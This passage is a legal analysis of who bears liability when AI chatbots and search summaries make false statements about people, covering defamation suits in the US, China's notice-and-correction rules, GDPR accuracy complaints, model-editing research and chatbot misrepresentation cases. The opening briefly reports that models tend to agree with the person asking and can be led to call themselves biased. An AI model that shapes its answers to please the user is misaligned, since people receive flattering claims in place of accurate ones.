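The theory is technically weak. A model can draw only on its training, the conversation and any documents or tools the company has connected to it. The number of people who received a particular falsehood would be in Google's server logs, which a public chatbot cannot normally access. One would expect a system that guesses to produce a figure as exact as 2,843,917. Models also tend to agree with the person asking, so a user who suspects bias can easily get a model to say it is politically biased.

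Even an accurate answer from the chatbot would not be enough to prove actual malice, which depends on what particular people at Google knew. If an engineer did build in such a bias, instructions, training examples or emails should show it. The chatbot's answer has helped Starbuck reach discovery, where he can request that evidence, but it can hardly replace it at trial. If other courts follow this part of the ruling, plaintiffs will have a reason to question a chatbot until it generates something that sounds like an admission.

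### A solar company that lost customers

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota with about 200 employees, has avoided most of the problems that defeated Walters. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had learned from Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued it. Google's AI Overview cited several sources, and the company says none of them contained the allegation.

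A business sued Google in March 2025, alleging that Google's AI had libeled it. One customer had ended a $150,000 contract that month even though the company's chief executive assured them the AI's statements were false. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the 30-day deadline, so in January 2026 a federal judge returned it to the Minnesota state court without ruling on the merits.

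According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the case is considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses. If that is right, Wolf River has to prove only negligence. The plaintiff in *Walters* lacked evidence of a safeguard that a reasonable publisher would have used. An obvious candidate here is checking whether the pages Google linked to mentioned a lawsuit. The Munich court thought such a comparison easy, but an American jury would also have to consider whether it is practical for every overview before anyone has complained.

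### Section 230 and text that nobody else wrote

Section 230, the federal law that shields online services, could end defamation cases over AI output before anyone argues about fault. It covers only information "provided by another information content provider", so a person defamed in a social network post can sue the post's author but not the network. The section defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

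An AI provider can argue that its model adds nothing of its own, because its output derives entirely from text other people wrote and a request the user typed. Courts have long protected search engines that show extracts from other people's pages, and they have also protected neutral tools that process what others supply. The law firm Katten, in its *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), cites *Goddard v. Google*, a 2009 case in which a woman sued over fraudulent advertisements and argued that Google's keyword tool had helped the advertisers write them. The judge held that offering the tool did not make Google an author of the advertisements.

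The opposing argument relies on the words "in whole or in part". The provider's system alone composed the sentence about Wolf River, and if the linked pages do not contain the accusation, no other person provided it. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that a website loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Inventing the false accusation seems a clear case of such a contribution. In a discussion of the Starbuck case, the law professors Volokh and Bambauer conclude that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision, have taken the same view, and Justice Neil Gorsuch expressed a similar one during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023.

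Those views are not holdings. Judge Cason decided *Walters* on other grounds, and Google did not raise Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck. Defendants usually raise such a powerful defence early, so Google's choice suggests limited confidence in it, though a company may also prefer not to risk an unfavourable ruling.

Immunity may depend on where the falsehood came from. If a search summary reproduces a newspaper's false report word for word, another author provided the information, and the defence is strong. It is also strong if a user typed in a false accusation for the chatbot to polish. A faithful paraphrase is the difficult case, because the meaning comes from the source but the wording comes from the provider. The case for immunity is weakest for a pure hallucination, which has no outside source.

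A court that drew the line this way would give providers a financial reason to keep summaries close to their sources, but not to choose good sources, since they would have immunity whether the report they repeated was true or false.

### Whether generated text is speech

Providers also invoke the First Amendment. The Constitution does not protect a company that knowingly spreads a damaging lie, so in a defamation case this argument affects how much fault the plaintiff has to prove. If AI output counts as protected speech, Starbuck has to prove actual malice and a private plaintiff has to prove at least negligence. Otherwise, a state could in theory impose strict liability.

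In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway was not persuaded by the defendants' free-speech argument because they had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025). Speech normally expresses somebody's message, and no one at the company meant to say what the chatbot wrote. The Munich judges gave Google's freedom of expression little weight for a similar reason.

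There are two good replies. First, the First Amendment also protects readers. A user who asks about a politician's record has an interest in the answer regardless of who or what wrote it, and heavy liability could deprive users of true answers along with false ones. Second, developers choose what their systems will and won't generate, much as editors do. In 2024 the Supreme Court recognised that social networks express themselves by selecting and arranging other people's posts, though Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether this holds when an AI system makes the selection.

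A company that emphasises its editorial choices makes it easier to argue that the false sentence is its own statement, which undermines its Section 230 defence. A plaintiff who insists that the output is not speech may have to explain how it can be a defamatory statement. So far the parties have mostly avoided these problems. In Starbuck's case, both sides accepted for purposes of the motion that he is a public figure, and Judge Adams applied the actual malice rule without considering whether it should apply to machine-generated text.

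### Does repeated notice turn an error into a knowing one?

Walters could not show that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing that the answer Riehl received "would probably be false". A plaintiff who has already complained to the company has a better argument on this point.

James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google for defamation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence, first for unspecified convictions and later for murdering three women. He complained on 27 and 31 May and again after 27 June, and says that Google privately apologised for an "unknown error". In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed, on the basis that Keene is a limited-purpose public figure who has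 to prove actual malice. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, adding statements from June to September 2026.

A newspaper publishes an article once, and what matters is what it knew at that moment, so a complaint the next day comes too late to prove malice. An AI system generates the statement again each time someone asks, and each answer is arguably a new publication. The company may have received a complaint long before it gives a particular answer. In this respect, notice helps a plaintiff more against an AI provider than against a newspaper.

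But a complaint does not by itself establish that a publisher knew a statement was false. People often deny true reports, and American courts do not treat a bare denial as proof that a publisher doubted its story. The evidence a person sends matters. Keene could show that he was not in prison, and Google could check that quickly. A complaint about a disputed business practice would leave more room for honest doubt about whether the statement was false.

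Notice of one falsehood also gives little warning of a different one. On 15 June 2026, by Keene's account, an AI Overview again stated that he was serving a life sentence, this time in Butner, North Carolina, which is essentially the error he had reported a year earlier. Another overview, in July, called him a "successful drug/gun dealer", which he had not complained about before, as far as the reported dates show. His argument is much stronger for the June statement than for the July one. Starbuck has the same problem, because his earliest complaints concerned Bard and Richard Spencer, not a shooting. Judge Adams accepted for now that his later letters might have listed the 22 statements in the lawsuit, though neither side had shown them to her.

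The notice must also reach the people responsible for the output. Google argued that letters to its legal department did not prove what its engineers knew. Judge Adams was not convinced that the legal department is separate from the people who police the system, because building and managing AI tools is a team effort. If later courts disagreed with her, a company could protect itself by keeping complaints away from its engineers.

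Finally, someone at the company has to expect the error to return. Suppose that after a complaint Google asks its system the same question 1,000 times. If the false sentence appears in 900 of the answers and Google leaves the system unchanged, it knows that the next user who asks will probably receive a falsehood. If the sentence appears once, Google knows only that another error is possible, which under Judge Cason's reasoning is not enough even for negligence. Serious efforts to fix the problem count against recklessness, even if they fail.

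This could give companies a reason not to run the test, since they can't know a rate they haven't measured. The Supreme Court limited that tactic in 1989, when it held that deliberately avoiding the truth can be evidence of actual malice. A provider that receives a documented complaint about an invented conviction and declines to repeat the search may have trouble justifying that refusal to a jury.

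All of this assumes that Section 230 does not apply. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that a service keeps its immunity for other people's content even after a victim reports that content, and other courts have followed. If that rule covered AI-generated text, Google could ignore Keene's complaints without risking defamation damages.

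## Notice and correction of false statements about people

American courts have not settled whether a provider may ignore a victim's complaint about an AI-generated falsehood. In China, under the Supreme People's Court's 2026 Opinions, a provider's liability for a false statement about a person now depends mainly on what the provider does after that person complains. Some months earlier, however, judges in Nanjing had held a provider liable for a conviction its AI invented, without relying on any complaint.

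### A lawyer with another man's conviction

Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, often searches for his own name. In September 2024 he found that Baidu, a Chinese search engine, was suggesting searches such as whether he had gone to prison and when he had been released. The AI answers shown with the results were inconsistent. A search for how long he had been out of prison produced an answer that correctly stated he was still practising and that nothing indicated he had ever been imprisoned. But on 30 September, a search for how many years "lawyer Li Xiaoliang" had been sentenced to produced the answer "three years", for causing an explosion. According to Red Star News, whose report draws on the judgment, the answer also displayed a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe.

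The answer linked to a real criminal judgment against another man with the lawyer's name. The system had combined that man's sentence with the lawyer's profession and face, much as another model merged two politicians into one "Senator Grundy".

Li had already sent a lawyer's letter to Baidu's legal department on 27 September, and had also tried the company's advertising hotline, its email address and the Beijing government's public hotline. He received replies, but by his account the false statements kept returning after Baidu said it had dealt with them. Legal Daily places the letter after the false answer, but the dates from the judgment put it three days before. The order matters under a notice rule, because a letter sent on 27 September could have covered the search suggestions and earlier answers, but not an answer that Baidu's system had not yet generated.

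He sued for deletion of the false information, an apology pinned to Baidu's home page for eight months, 150,000 yuan for lost working time, and damages for distress.

Baidu first argued that the content came from third-party websites and that it had acted once it received Li's court papers. On appeal, it said its model was poor at telling apart people with the same name and had matched Li's public photograph to a page about someone else. It also blamed the query, in which "lawyer" was not the main term. Li answered that he would hardly search for his own prison sentence and had clicked on a search that Baidu suggested. Baidu also argued that it could not have foreseen the harm and that the law should treat its technology as neutral.

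The Jiangbei New Area court in Nanjing ruled for Li. It reasoned that the photograph left no doubt about whom the answer described, and that Baidu was at fault because it had used AI to process search content and combine the text with the picture. The court found no infringement in the search suggestions, although Li said one of them had led him to the false answer.

This ground for finding fault is brief. It resembles the Munich court's reasoning about authorship more than the Hangzhou court's three duties of care, because it rests on what Baidu's system did to the material, not on how its safeguards compared with those of competitors. Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University, argues more fully in Legal Daily that hallucination is a systemic risk companies know about, and that false accusations of crime are a high-risk kind of content that Baidu was able to prevent. He also thinks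 the safe harbour could not apply, because Baidu had generated new false content instead of relaying someone else's.

The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court rejected Baidu's appeal and upheld the judgment. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) almost certainly concerns the same case, since the court, subject and outcome match, although it loosely says the court "upheld an appeal". Li discussed the result with reporters on 9 May, before MLex published its report on 12 June.

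He won only a written apology. The judges refused him money because the technology was at an early stage and Baidu had taken remedial steps. According to Chambers' *Defamation & Reputation Management 2026* (2026), damages for distress in Chinese defamation cases normally range from 2,000 to 50,000 yuan, and a lost job counts as an economic loss. The man in the conviction case could claim his salary in China if he could prove that he lost his job because of the summary.

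Baidu did not apologise within the ten days the judgment allowed, so Li had to apply for enforcement. The apology, which he had received by 22 September 2026, described hallucination as hard to avoid anywhere in the world at the time. Baidu had also applied for a retrial, but there was no decision by that date. Its chatbot, Wenxin, had stopped answering questions about Li, though it still answered questions about other lawyers. Li complains that this affects everyone who shares his name, and is considering another lawsuit.

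### Article 7 and the duty to act on a notice

Article 7 of the Opinions, in force since 7 September 2026, sets a different test from the one in Nanjing. If a system automatically generates content that infringes someone's reputation, privacy or other personality rights, the provider is liable for the damage if the victim notifies it and it does not promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping the system from generating the content. According to the Supreme People's Court, the notice must include preliminary evidence of the infringement and the victim's real identity.

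A screenshot proves that the system generated a statement, but the victim also needs some evidence that it is false. As in Keene's dispute with Google, an invented conviction is easier to disprove than an accusation about business practices. Li could have relied on his licence, which a Chinese lawyer loses if a court convicts him of an intentional crime. Article 7 does not define how much evidence is "preliminary" or set a deadline in days.

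Article 7 is modelled on the safe harbour in Article 1195 of the Civil Code, which was written for services that carry their users' posts. The victim notifies the platform, which must forward the notice to the user and take measures suited to the evidence and the type of service. If the platform delays, it shares the user's liability for any additional damage that results. Under Article 1196, the user can contest the complaint, and if the complainant then takes no further action within a reasonable time, the platform must lift the measures.

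Much of this procedure depends on a user having written the post. When a model generates a claim that someone was convicted of a crime, no author exists to receive the notice or contest it. If the claim is true, only the provider can defend it, and the provider may readily suppress it when a convicted fraudster calls it a hallucination. The Code makes people liable for harm that their mistaken notices cause, but a user who never learns that an answer existed cannot claim compensation.

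The lack of a human author also makes it unclear which damage the provider must compensate. Article 1195 limits a platform's liability for acting late to the additional damage, whereas Article 7 refers to the damage caused, without that limit. A victim could argue that a provider which ignores a complaint also owes compensation for earlier harm. The provider could reply that its only breach was the delay. *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026) reports that a provider that acts in time owes no compensation.

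According to People's Court Daily, the drafters borrowed the safe harbour because they saw close similarities between infringement by generative AI and ordinary online infringement in the parties involved, the values at stake and the setting. They also had a practical reason. According to Beijing News, Zhou Jiahai of the Supreme People's Court thinks a provider cannot check every answer in advance, but can and should take the necessary measures once a victim has notified it.

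Cheng Xiao had argued against this approach in March 2026, six months before the Court adopted it. In his view, the safe harbour exists for services that transmit, store or link to information their users supply, without editing it. He argues that an AI provider takes part in making the content, so the output is its own act and the ordinary fault rule should apply from the start. He accepts that the user's conduct and the limits of the technology still count when a court judges fault, so the provider would not be liable for everything. Other Chinese scholars disagree. Xu Wei, for instance, would not treat AI providers as content providers, because they control the output less and Chinese legislation has few rules on content providers' liability.

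A provider that cannot foresee a particular answer can still foresee a type of error, as with the invented campus in Hangzhou. Baidu could have expected its system to confuse people with the same name. The drafters' argument is therefore a better reason to excuse an isolated error than to excuse a known type of error that the provider has done nothing about.

The safe harbour fits better when the unlawful material comes from someone else. In a copyright case described by Qilu Evening News, an AI search engine's top result for two television series was a third party's link to pirated copies. The provider was not liable, because existing technology could not recognise such links automatically and the provider had acted promptly once it learned of them. Deleting the link dealt with that complaint, whereas in Li's case Baidu had no false page to delete.

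### When the error is obvious

Article 1197 of the Civil Code contains an exception that Chinese lawyers call the "red flag" rule. A platform that knows or should know about an infringement is liable if it does nothing, even if nobody has complained. The Opinions have no separate article on this, but according to People's Court Daily, the Court's adjudication committee said judges could still apply Article 1197 to AI providers.

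The Court has not described what an obvious infringement by a model would look like. Users' private conversations are too numerous for staff to read, so a provider will rarely know of a single answer. It could more easily know of a pattern, for example if its own tests showed that the system regularly assigned criminal judgments to the wrong person. An earlier complaint about a slightly different version of the same accusation might also be enough.

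If Li's letter of 27 September mentioned AI answers about prison, Baidu had notice, and the question would be whether three days was long enough to act. If it mentioned only search suggestions, he would have to rely on Article 1197 or on the general fault rule in Article 3. Article 7 doesn't state that a notice is the only route to liability, but its heading calls for caution in holding providers liable, and a judge who took that seriously might well reject a claim like Li's. In that respect the Nanjing ruling was more generous to victims than the guidance that followed it.

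Under Article 8, a victim who needs a quick remedy more than money can ask a judge to order someone to stop infringing personality rights before a full trial. The applicant has to know about the statement and have evidence that waiting would cause irreparable harm. Article 8 applies a general rule in Article 997 of the Civil Code to AI cases, and these orders can serve much the same purpose as the German injunctions against Google.

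### Users who induce or publish a falsehood

The rest of Article 7 makes users liable if they maliciously induce a system to generate infringing content, for example through their prompts. If the provider receives a notice and fails to stop generating the content or to block the prompts, the victim can claim against both the user and the provider under Article 1195. In these cases someone other than the provider is responsible for the content, as the safe harbour assumes, so the provider's position is much closer to a social network's.

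A Guangzhou Internet Court case, which Yangcheng Evening News reported in August 2026, shows what inducement can involve. An executive of a listed investment company was under criminal investigation. A man named Cao, who ran a financial account on the messaging app WeChat, gave an AI app a 1,700-character document with supposed details of the crimes and asked for an article of at least 10,000 characters. After seven rounds the app had generated more than 15,000 characters, including claims that the company had inflated its profits. Cao published the article, which drew 11,000 views. The court found that he had fed the system false material, used prompts that encouraged infringement, and published the result without checking it or labelling it as AI-generated. He had to apologise and pay compensation.

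Article 7's rule on malicious users does not cover most users who spread a hallucination, because they have no malicious intent. The Beijing Internet Court described a ruling on such a case in March 2026. After a livestreaming host died, a man asked an AI system to write a voice-over about the death that would encourage people to look after their health. He then asked it to add details from online reports. The system searched several platforms and revised the script, which he read out unchanged in a video. The script included claims that the host had worked 15 hours a day and that the host's team had pressed for more broadcasts against a doctor's advice.

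The host's agency sued for 30,000 yuan. By then the man had deleted the video, and he submitted a screen recording to prove that the AI system had written the script from published articles. The Beijing Internet Court held that users must make the necessary checks before publishing AI-generated content. The man had cited no sources, had not checked their reliability, and could not prove the claims. Viewers had criticised the agency in the comments, which showed harm to its reputation. The court ordered an apology and compensation, but the published account does not give the exact amount. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) adds that he had failed to label the video as AI-generated.

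The duty to check is reasonable for someone who chooses to address the public, and it stops people from using a chatbot as an excuse for spreading a rumour. It also gives the victim someone to sue, who is easier to identify than the cause of an error inside a model. But the rule does little about false answers that readers don't share, like the one the employer receives in the conviction case.

### Accuracy as a right under European data protection law

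Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, even if no one has complained. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected, and the controller normally has one month to respond.

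Someone who uses this right need not prove damage to reputation, or that anyone else read the statement. A wrong date of birth is enough. In April 2024, the Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb filed its first complaint against OpenAI, in Austria, for a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block it for prompts such as the person's name only by blocking all other information about that person too.

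In April 2023 the Italian data protection authority required OpenAI to let people have false information about themselves corrected, or erased where correction was technically impossible. OpenAI introduced a way to request erasure and told the authority that it could not yet correct inaccuracies.

In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely said he had killed two of his sons, tried to kill a third, and was serving a 21-year sentence. The answer also gave the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town, so people who knew him could easily have recognised him. By the time of the complaint, OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to web search, and it no longer generated the story. noyb nevertheless asked the Norwegian authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output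 and adjust the model, arguing that the false data might still be inside the model even if users no longer saw it.

The complaints have progressed slowly. The Austrian authority passed the first to the Irish Data Protection Commission because OpenAI has its European base in Dublin. In March 2025 the Irish commission said it was still working on that complaint, and the second was also pending.

Italy acted faster, but mostly on other grounds. In December 2024 its data protection authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis, failing to inform people properly, not reporting a data breach and lacking age checks. The Court of Rome annulled the fine, the largest European penalty against a chatbot provider, in March 2026. Because false statements were not among the announced grounds, the annulment is weak evidence of how a court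 would apply Article 5(1)(d) to a hallucination.

OpenAI's best defence is probably the phrase "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed", which qualifies the duty of accuracy in Article 5(1)(d). A provider can argue that a chatbot's purpose is to generate plausible text, without promising that it is true. In a 2024 report on ChatGPT, a taskforce of European data protection authorities accepted that the purpose of training is not necessarily to provide accurate information, but noted that users are likely to take the answers as accurate. Warnings about errors therefore help a provider meet its duty of transparency but are not enough to meet its duty of accuracy.

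What a person can demand to have rectified is also disputed. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, so the rights apply only to a system's inputs and outputs. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took the more cautious view that whether a model contains personal data depends on the case. On the Hamburg view, Holmen would have a claim about the answer but not about the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

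For search engines, the EU Court of Justice has brought these rights closer to a notice rule. In December 2022 it held that someone who wants a link removed because the page is false must provide the evidence that can reasonably be expected of them to show that the information is manifestly inaccurate. The search engine does not have to investigate for itself. Google could argue that this lighter duty also applies to AI summaries, but the Munich court's distinction between listing a page and writing an answer would be a serious obstacle.

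The GDPR protects only natural persons, so the publishers in Munich could not have used it. For individuals it is broader than Article 7. It covers trivial errors as well as defamatory ones, a regulator can act for the victim free of charge, and a controller sued for damages has to prove that it was not responsible. Its weakness so far is that regulators take a long time to reach a decision.

### What correcting a model involves

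Li and Holmen each wanted an AI system to stop making a false statement about them. How hard that is depends on where the statement came from.

A provider can correct a search summary quickly if a page the system retrieved is wrong. Once the publisher changes the page or the provider excludes it, the system can use better sources for its next answer. This fix is also the easiest to check. It would not have worked for Li, because the judgment the system retrieved was accurate. Baidu would have had to change how its system decides whether a page is about the person in the query, for example by requiring an age, employer or profession to match as well as the name.

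A provider can install filters in hours without changing the model. One type blocks certain queries and another scans each answer before the user sees it. However, a filter catches only what matches its pattern. A filter for "three years' imprisonment" would miss an answer describing Li as a former prisoner. A filter for his name would have the same drawback as Copilot's filter on Bernklau and would also affect everyone who shares his name, which seems to be what happened with Wenxin. A second model that checks whether each answer accuses a particular person of a crime would catch more rewordings, but it would need extra computing and make some mistakes of its own.

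Changing the model itself is harder. Researchers have developed methods that alter a small part of its parameters. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues traced where a model processes a fact about a named subject. They then calculated a small change to one layer that made the model state a new fact about that subject, while its statements about other subjects stayed roughly the same. In one demonstration, the edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

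Such edits often don't carry over to related facts. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether a model that has learned a new fact also updates what follows from it. For example, if the model learns that someone has a different parent, it may also need to update that person's siblings. The editing methods mostly failed to make consistent changes, and putting the new fact in the model's prompt worked better. Deletion is also unreliable. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, recovered supposedly deleted facts from an edited model in 38% of attempts.

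Holmen's case raises a further problem, because there may be no stored fact to edit. No text is likely to have described him as a murderer. The model probably had very little information about him and filled the gap with the kind of story that often follows a name in the news. Retraining without the documents that contain the accusation would be very expensive, and it would not help if there were none. Magnussen and Böhme prefer training the model to abstain when it is uncertain about a person. This would address the cause, but it would also change answers about many people who had not complained.

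A corrected falsehood can come back because the system picks each word partly at random and can answer differently when asked a different question. Baidu's system answered correctly when asked how long Li had been out of prison, but within days it answered wrongly when asked how many years he had been sentenced to. The second question assumes that he was sentenced, and models tend to answer as if such assumptions were true.

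This also makes it hard to establish that a correction has worked. Suppose the false sentence still appears in one answer out of 1,000 after the fix. If the provider asks the question 1,000 times, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) that it will not see the error. If 10,000 users ask, about ten will see it. If the provider gets 1,000 answers without the error, it can conclude only that the error rate for that wording of the question is below about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A new version of the model can then undo the correction, because the developer tuned the correction to the old version.

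The legal question is therefore how much a notice covers. If it covers only the exact words, a provider can comply with every notice while its system keeps producing new versions of the accusation. Article 7 requires providers to stop generating "infringing content", which a judge could read as covering the accusation in any wording. Similarly, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2019 that a national court may order a host, such as a social network, to remove posts equivalent to one the court has found unlawful, as long as the host does not have to assess the differences itself. Recognising that "served time for a bombing" repeats "got three years for causing an explosion" seems to require little judgment. But treating every later mistake about Li as a breach of the same duty would go too far.

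Chinese regulation requires providers to do more than filter output. Article 14 of the 2023 Interim Measures, as Cheng reports, requires a provider that discovers unlawful content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. A court could use that duty to decide what counts as a "necessary measure" under Article 7, at least when the falsehood keeps returning despite filtering. Further training for each complaint would be disproportionate, but providers could group similar complaints and train on them together.

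### Victims who never see the statement

Li discovered the false conviction because he regularly searches his own name. The German doctor in Aachen heard about the false statement about him from a colleague. The man in the conviction case probably has neither advantage. If he searches his own name after the rejection, he may get a correct answer, since the system does not give everyone the same answer. He cannot send a notice without a copy of what the employer read, and Article 7 does not help him unless he sends one.

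The rule therefore works best for those who monitor their reputation, such as celebrities, lawyers and companies. It also works for a false statement that keeps appearing, because the first complaint can stop later readers from seeing it. It does not undo a decision that someone has already made based on one answer.

How much the notice rule affects providers depends on how many victims find out. Suppose a system falsely accuses 1,000 people of crimes in a year, and 30 of them notice and complain. A provider that deals promptly with those 30 complaints has met its duty under Article 7. Preventing the other 970 accusations would reduce its liability only if a court applied the red flag rule or the general fault rule. The provider therefore has more reason to handle complaints quickly than to stop its model from confusing one person with another.

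Chinese law has a related gap over who must have read the statement. Cheng argues that, as in American defamation law, someone other than the victim must have seen the answer. In Li's case the courts accepted that such an answer would necessarily lower his standing, and the press accounts mention no other reader. A stricter court might require another reader, but the Opinions do not oblige a provider that receives a notice to tell the victim how often, or to whom, its system gave the answer.

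European law comes closer to filling this gap. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a controller that rectifies or erases personal data must inform each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person the data concern asks who the recipients are, the controller must say. If a court treated the employer as a recipient, the search company would have to tell the employer that the conviction was false, and the man could learn who had read about it. The company would probably object that it does not know who most of its users are because they search without logging in. That objection is weaker for a chatbot whose users have accounts.

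Checking before publication would help people who never complain. In Legal Daily, scholars including Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law propose that platforms simplify their review of everyday topics but verify accusations of crime against authoritative databases or several independent sources. Only a small share of answers would need this verification, those in which an error does the most damage. Platforms would have to check that the accusation concerns the right person as well as that it is true. Baidu's answer already linked to an authoritative source, a court judgment, and a database would have confirmed only that a man called Li Xiaoliang had gone to prison for three years.

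## Warnings, reliance and promises made by a chatbot

The man in the conviction case never saw any warning shown beside the search summary. Chatbot users have usually seen a warning, and they may have clicked to accept terms that make them bear the risk of errors. If a user acts on a false answer and loses money, the provider will argue that the user should not have trusted it.

### What a warning does in law

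In law, reliance means acting on a statement because one believes it. The law usually compensates people for the resulting losses only if it was reasonable to believe the statement, which depends mainly on who made it and how easy it was to check.

A warning can defeat a claim by making reliance unreasonable. In *Walters*, the court weighed the warnings together with the journalist's own reasons for doubt. A warning can also be part of the care that a provider owes. The Hangzhou court required visible notices for this reason, so a provider that displays them has met one of its duties, even towards a user who overlooked them. A provider can also try to exclude liability through a clause in the user agreement. It needs such a clause most when it was careless and the user reasonably trusted the chatbot, because otherwise it would probably win without one.

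An exclusion clause binds only people who agreed to it, so it cannot affect the man in the conviction case. On-screen notices may not defeat his claim either, because the Munich court held Google liable even though readers could have checked its summary.

### A refund rule that Air Canada did not have

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the answer, he could apply for one within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. He booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. But the airline did not accept applications after travel, and the words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page with the correct rule.

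He applied within a week and argued by email for months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had given "misleading words", but pointed to the link.

The dispute led to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, so Mr Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was false or misleading, that it had made the statement negligently, that he had reasonably relied on it, and that he had lost money as a result. The airline owed him a duty of care because he was its customer. Rivers rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, because it was just part of the airline's website.

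The airline's better argument was that Mr Moffatt could have found the correct rule with one click. Rivers answered that Mr Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the website more accurate than another, and that customers should not have to check one part against another. He accepted that Mr Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute had he known he would have to pay full fare. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 including interest and fees.

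The airline's weak defence makes it hard to know how widely the ruling applies. Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff but never produced them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a contract could exclude this liability. The airline also did not say what kind of chatbot it used. The program may have displayed a prewritten answer that someone at the company got wrong, which would make the error less like a hallucination. Rivers did not mention any notice that the chatbot could make mistakes. A company with such a notice, and evidence that it had tested its system, would have had stronger arguments on both negligence and reliance.

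In a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. In the same thread, which Daly (2024) also joined, another member wondered whether the missing terms would have held up against a consumer.

### Later cases in Germany and the United States

The closest later ruling is the Hamm judgment of May 2026 on the clinic chatbot that invented specialist titles for two doctors. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes it as consistent with *Moffatt* and treats the two cases as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website.

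German unfair competition law forbids a misleading commercial statement if it could lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise have made, so the Hamm court did not need proof that any patient had relied on the chatbot's false answers. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which brought the case and published the judgment, had put the questions to the chatbot in April 2025. The clinic argued that the public knows AI answers can be wrong, and that patients would also read the doctors' profiles on its website, which were accurate. The court rejected this argument and ruled for the association on every point.

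After the association's letter, the clinic switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained "Facharzt", the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that suppressed the word in answers. The judges also took the ease of this repair as evidence that the clinic had enough control over the chatbot to be responsible for it. That reasoning could discourage companies from making quick repairs, but a company that leaves a known error in place risks worse consequences. Because the association sought an injunction, the court did not decide whether a patient who had chosen the clinic for those titles could recover money.

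The United States has no well-known ruling of this kind, so lawyers there argue from older doctrine. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on the website of a Syracuse University law journal, starts from apparent authority, the rule that a company is bound if it leads customers reasonably to believe that someone may speak for it. The article argues that customers have no reason to fact-check a company's own chatbot. But apparent authority is hard to apply to a chatbot, because American agency law does not recognise a computer program as an agent. Contract law is simpler to apply. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, a person can form a contract with a company's automated system even if no employee reviewed the exchange. The customer still has to show that the chatbot's answer was a term of the contract.

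### What the small print can exclude

A 1993 EU directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts limits how far a provider can settle its liability through its terms of use. A term that the consumer could not negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer.

An annex gives examples of terms that may be unfair, including those that exclude liability for a consumer's death or injury, that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the company performs its contract badly, or that limit a company's obligation to honour commitments made by its agents. The last example could help the customer in the refund case if a court treated a chatbot's commitments like an employee's.

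The annex is only indicative, and some member states are stricter. German law voids any standard term that excludes liability for negligent injury to life, body or health, or for any harm caused by gross negligence. It also gives individually agreed promises priority over standard terms, although a shop would dispute that a chatbot's answer is an individual agreement.

In 2012 the EU Court of Justice held that judges may not rewrite an unfair term into a milder one. A company that excludes all liability may therefore lose the entire clause, so it has a reason to write a narrower one.

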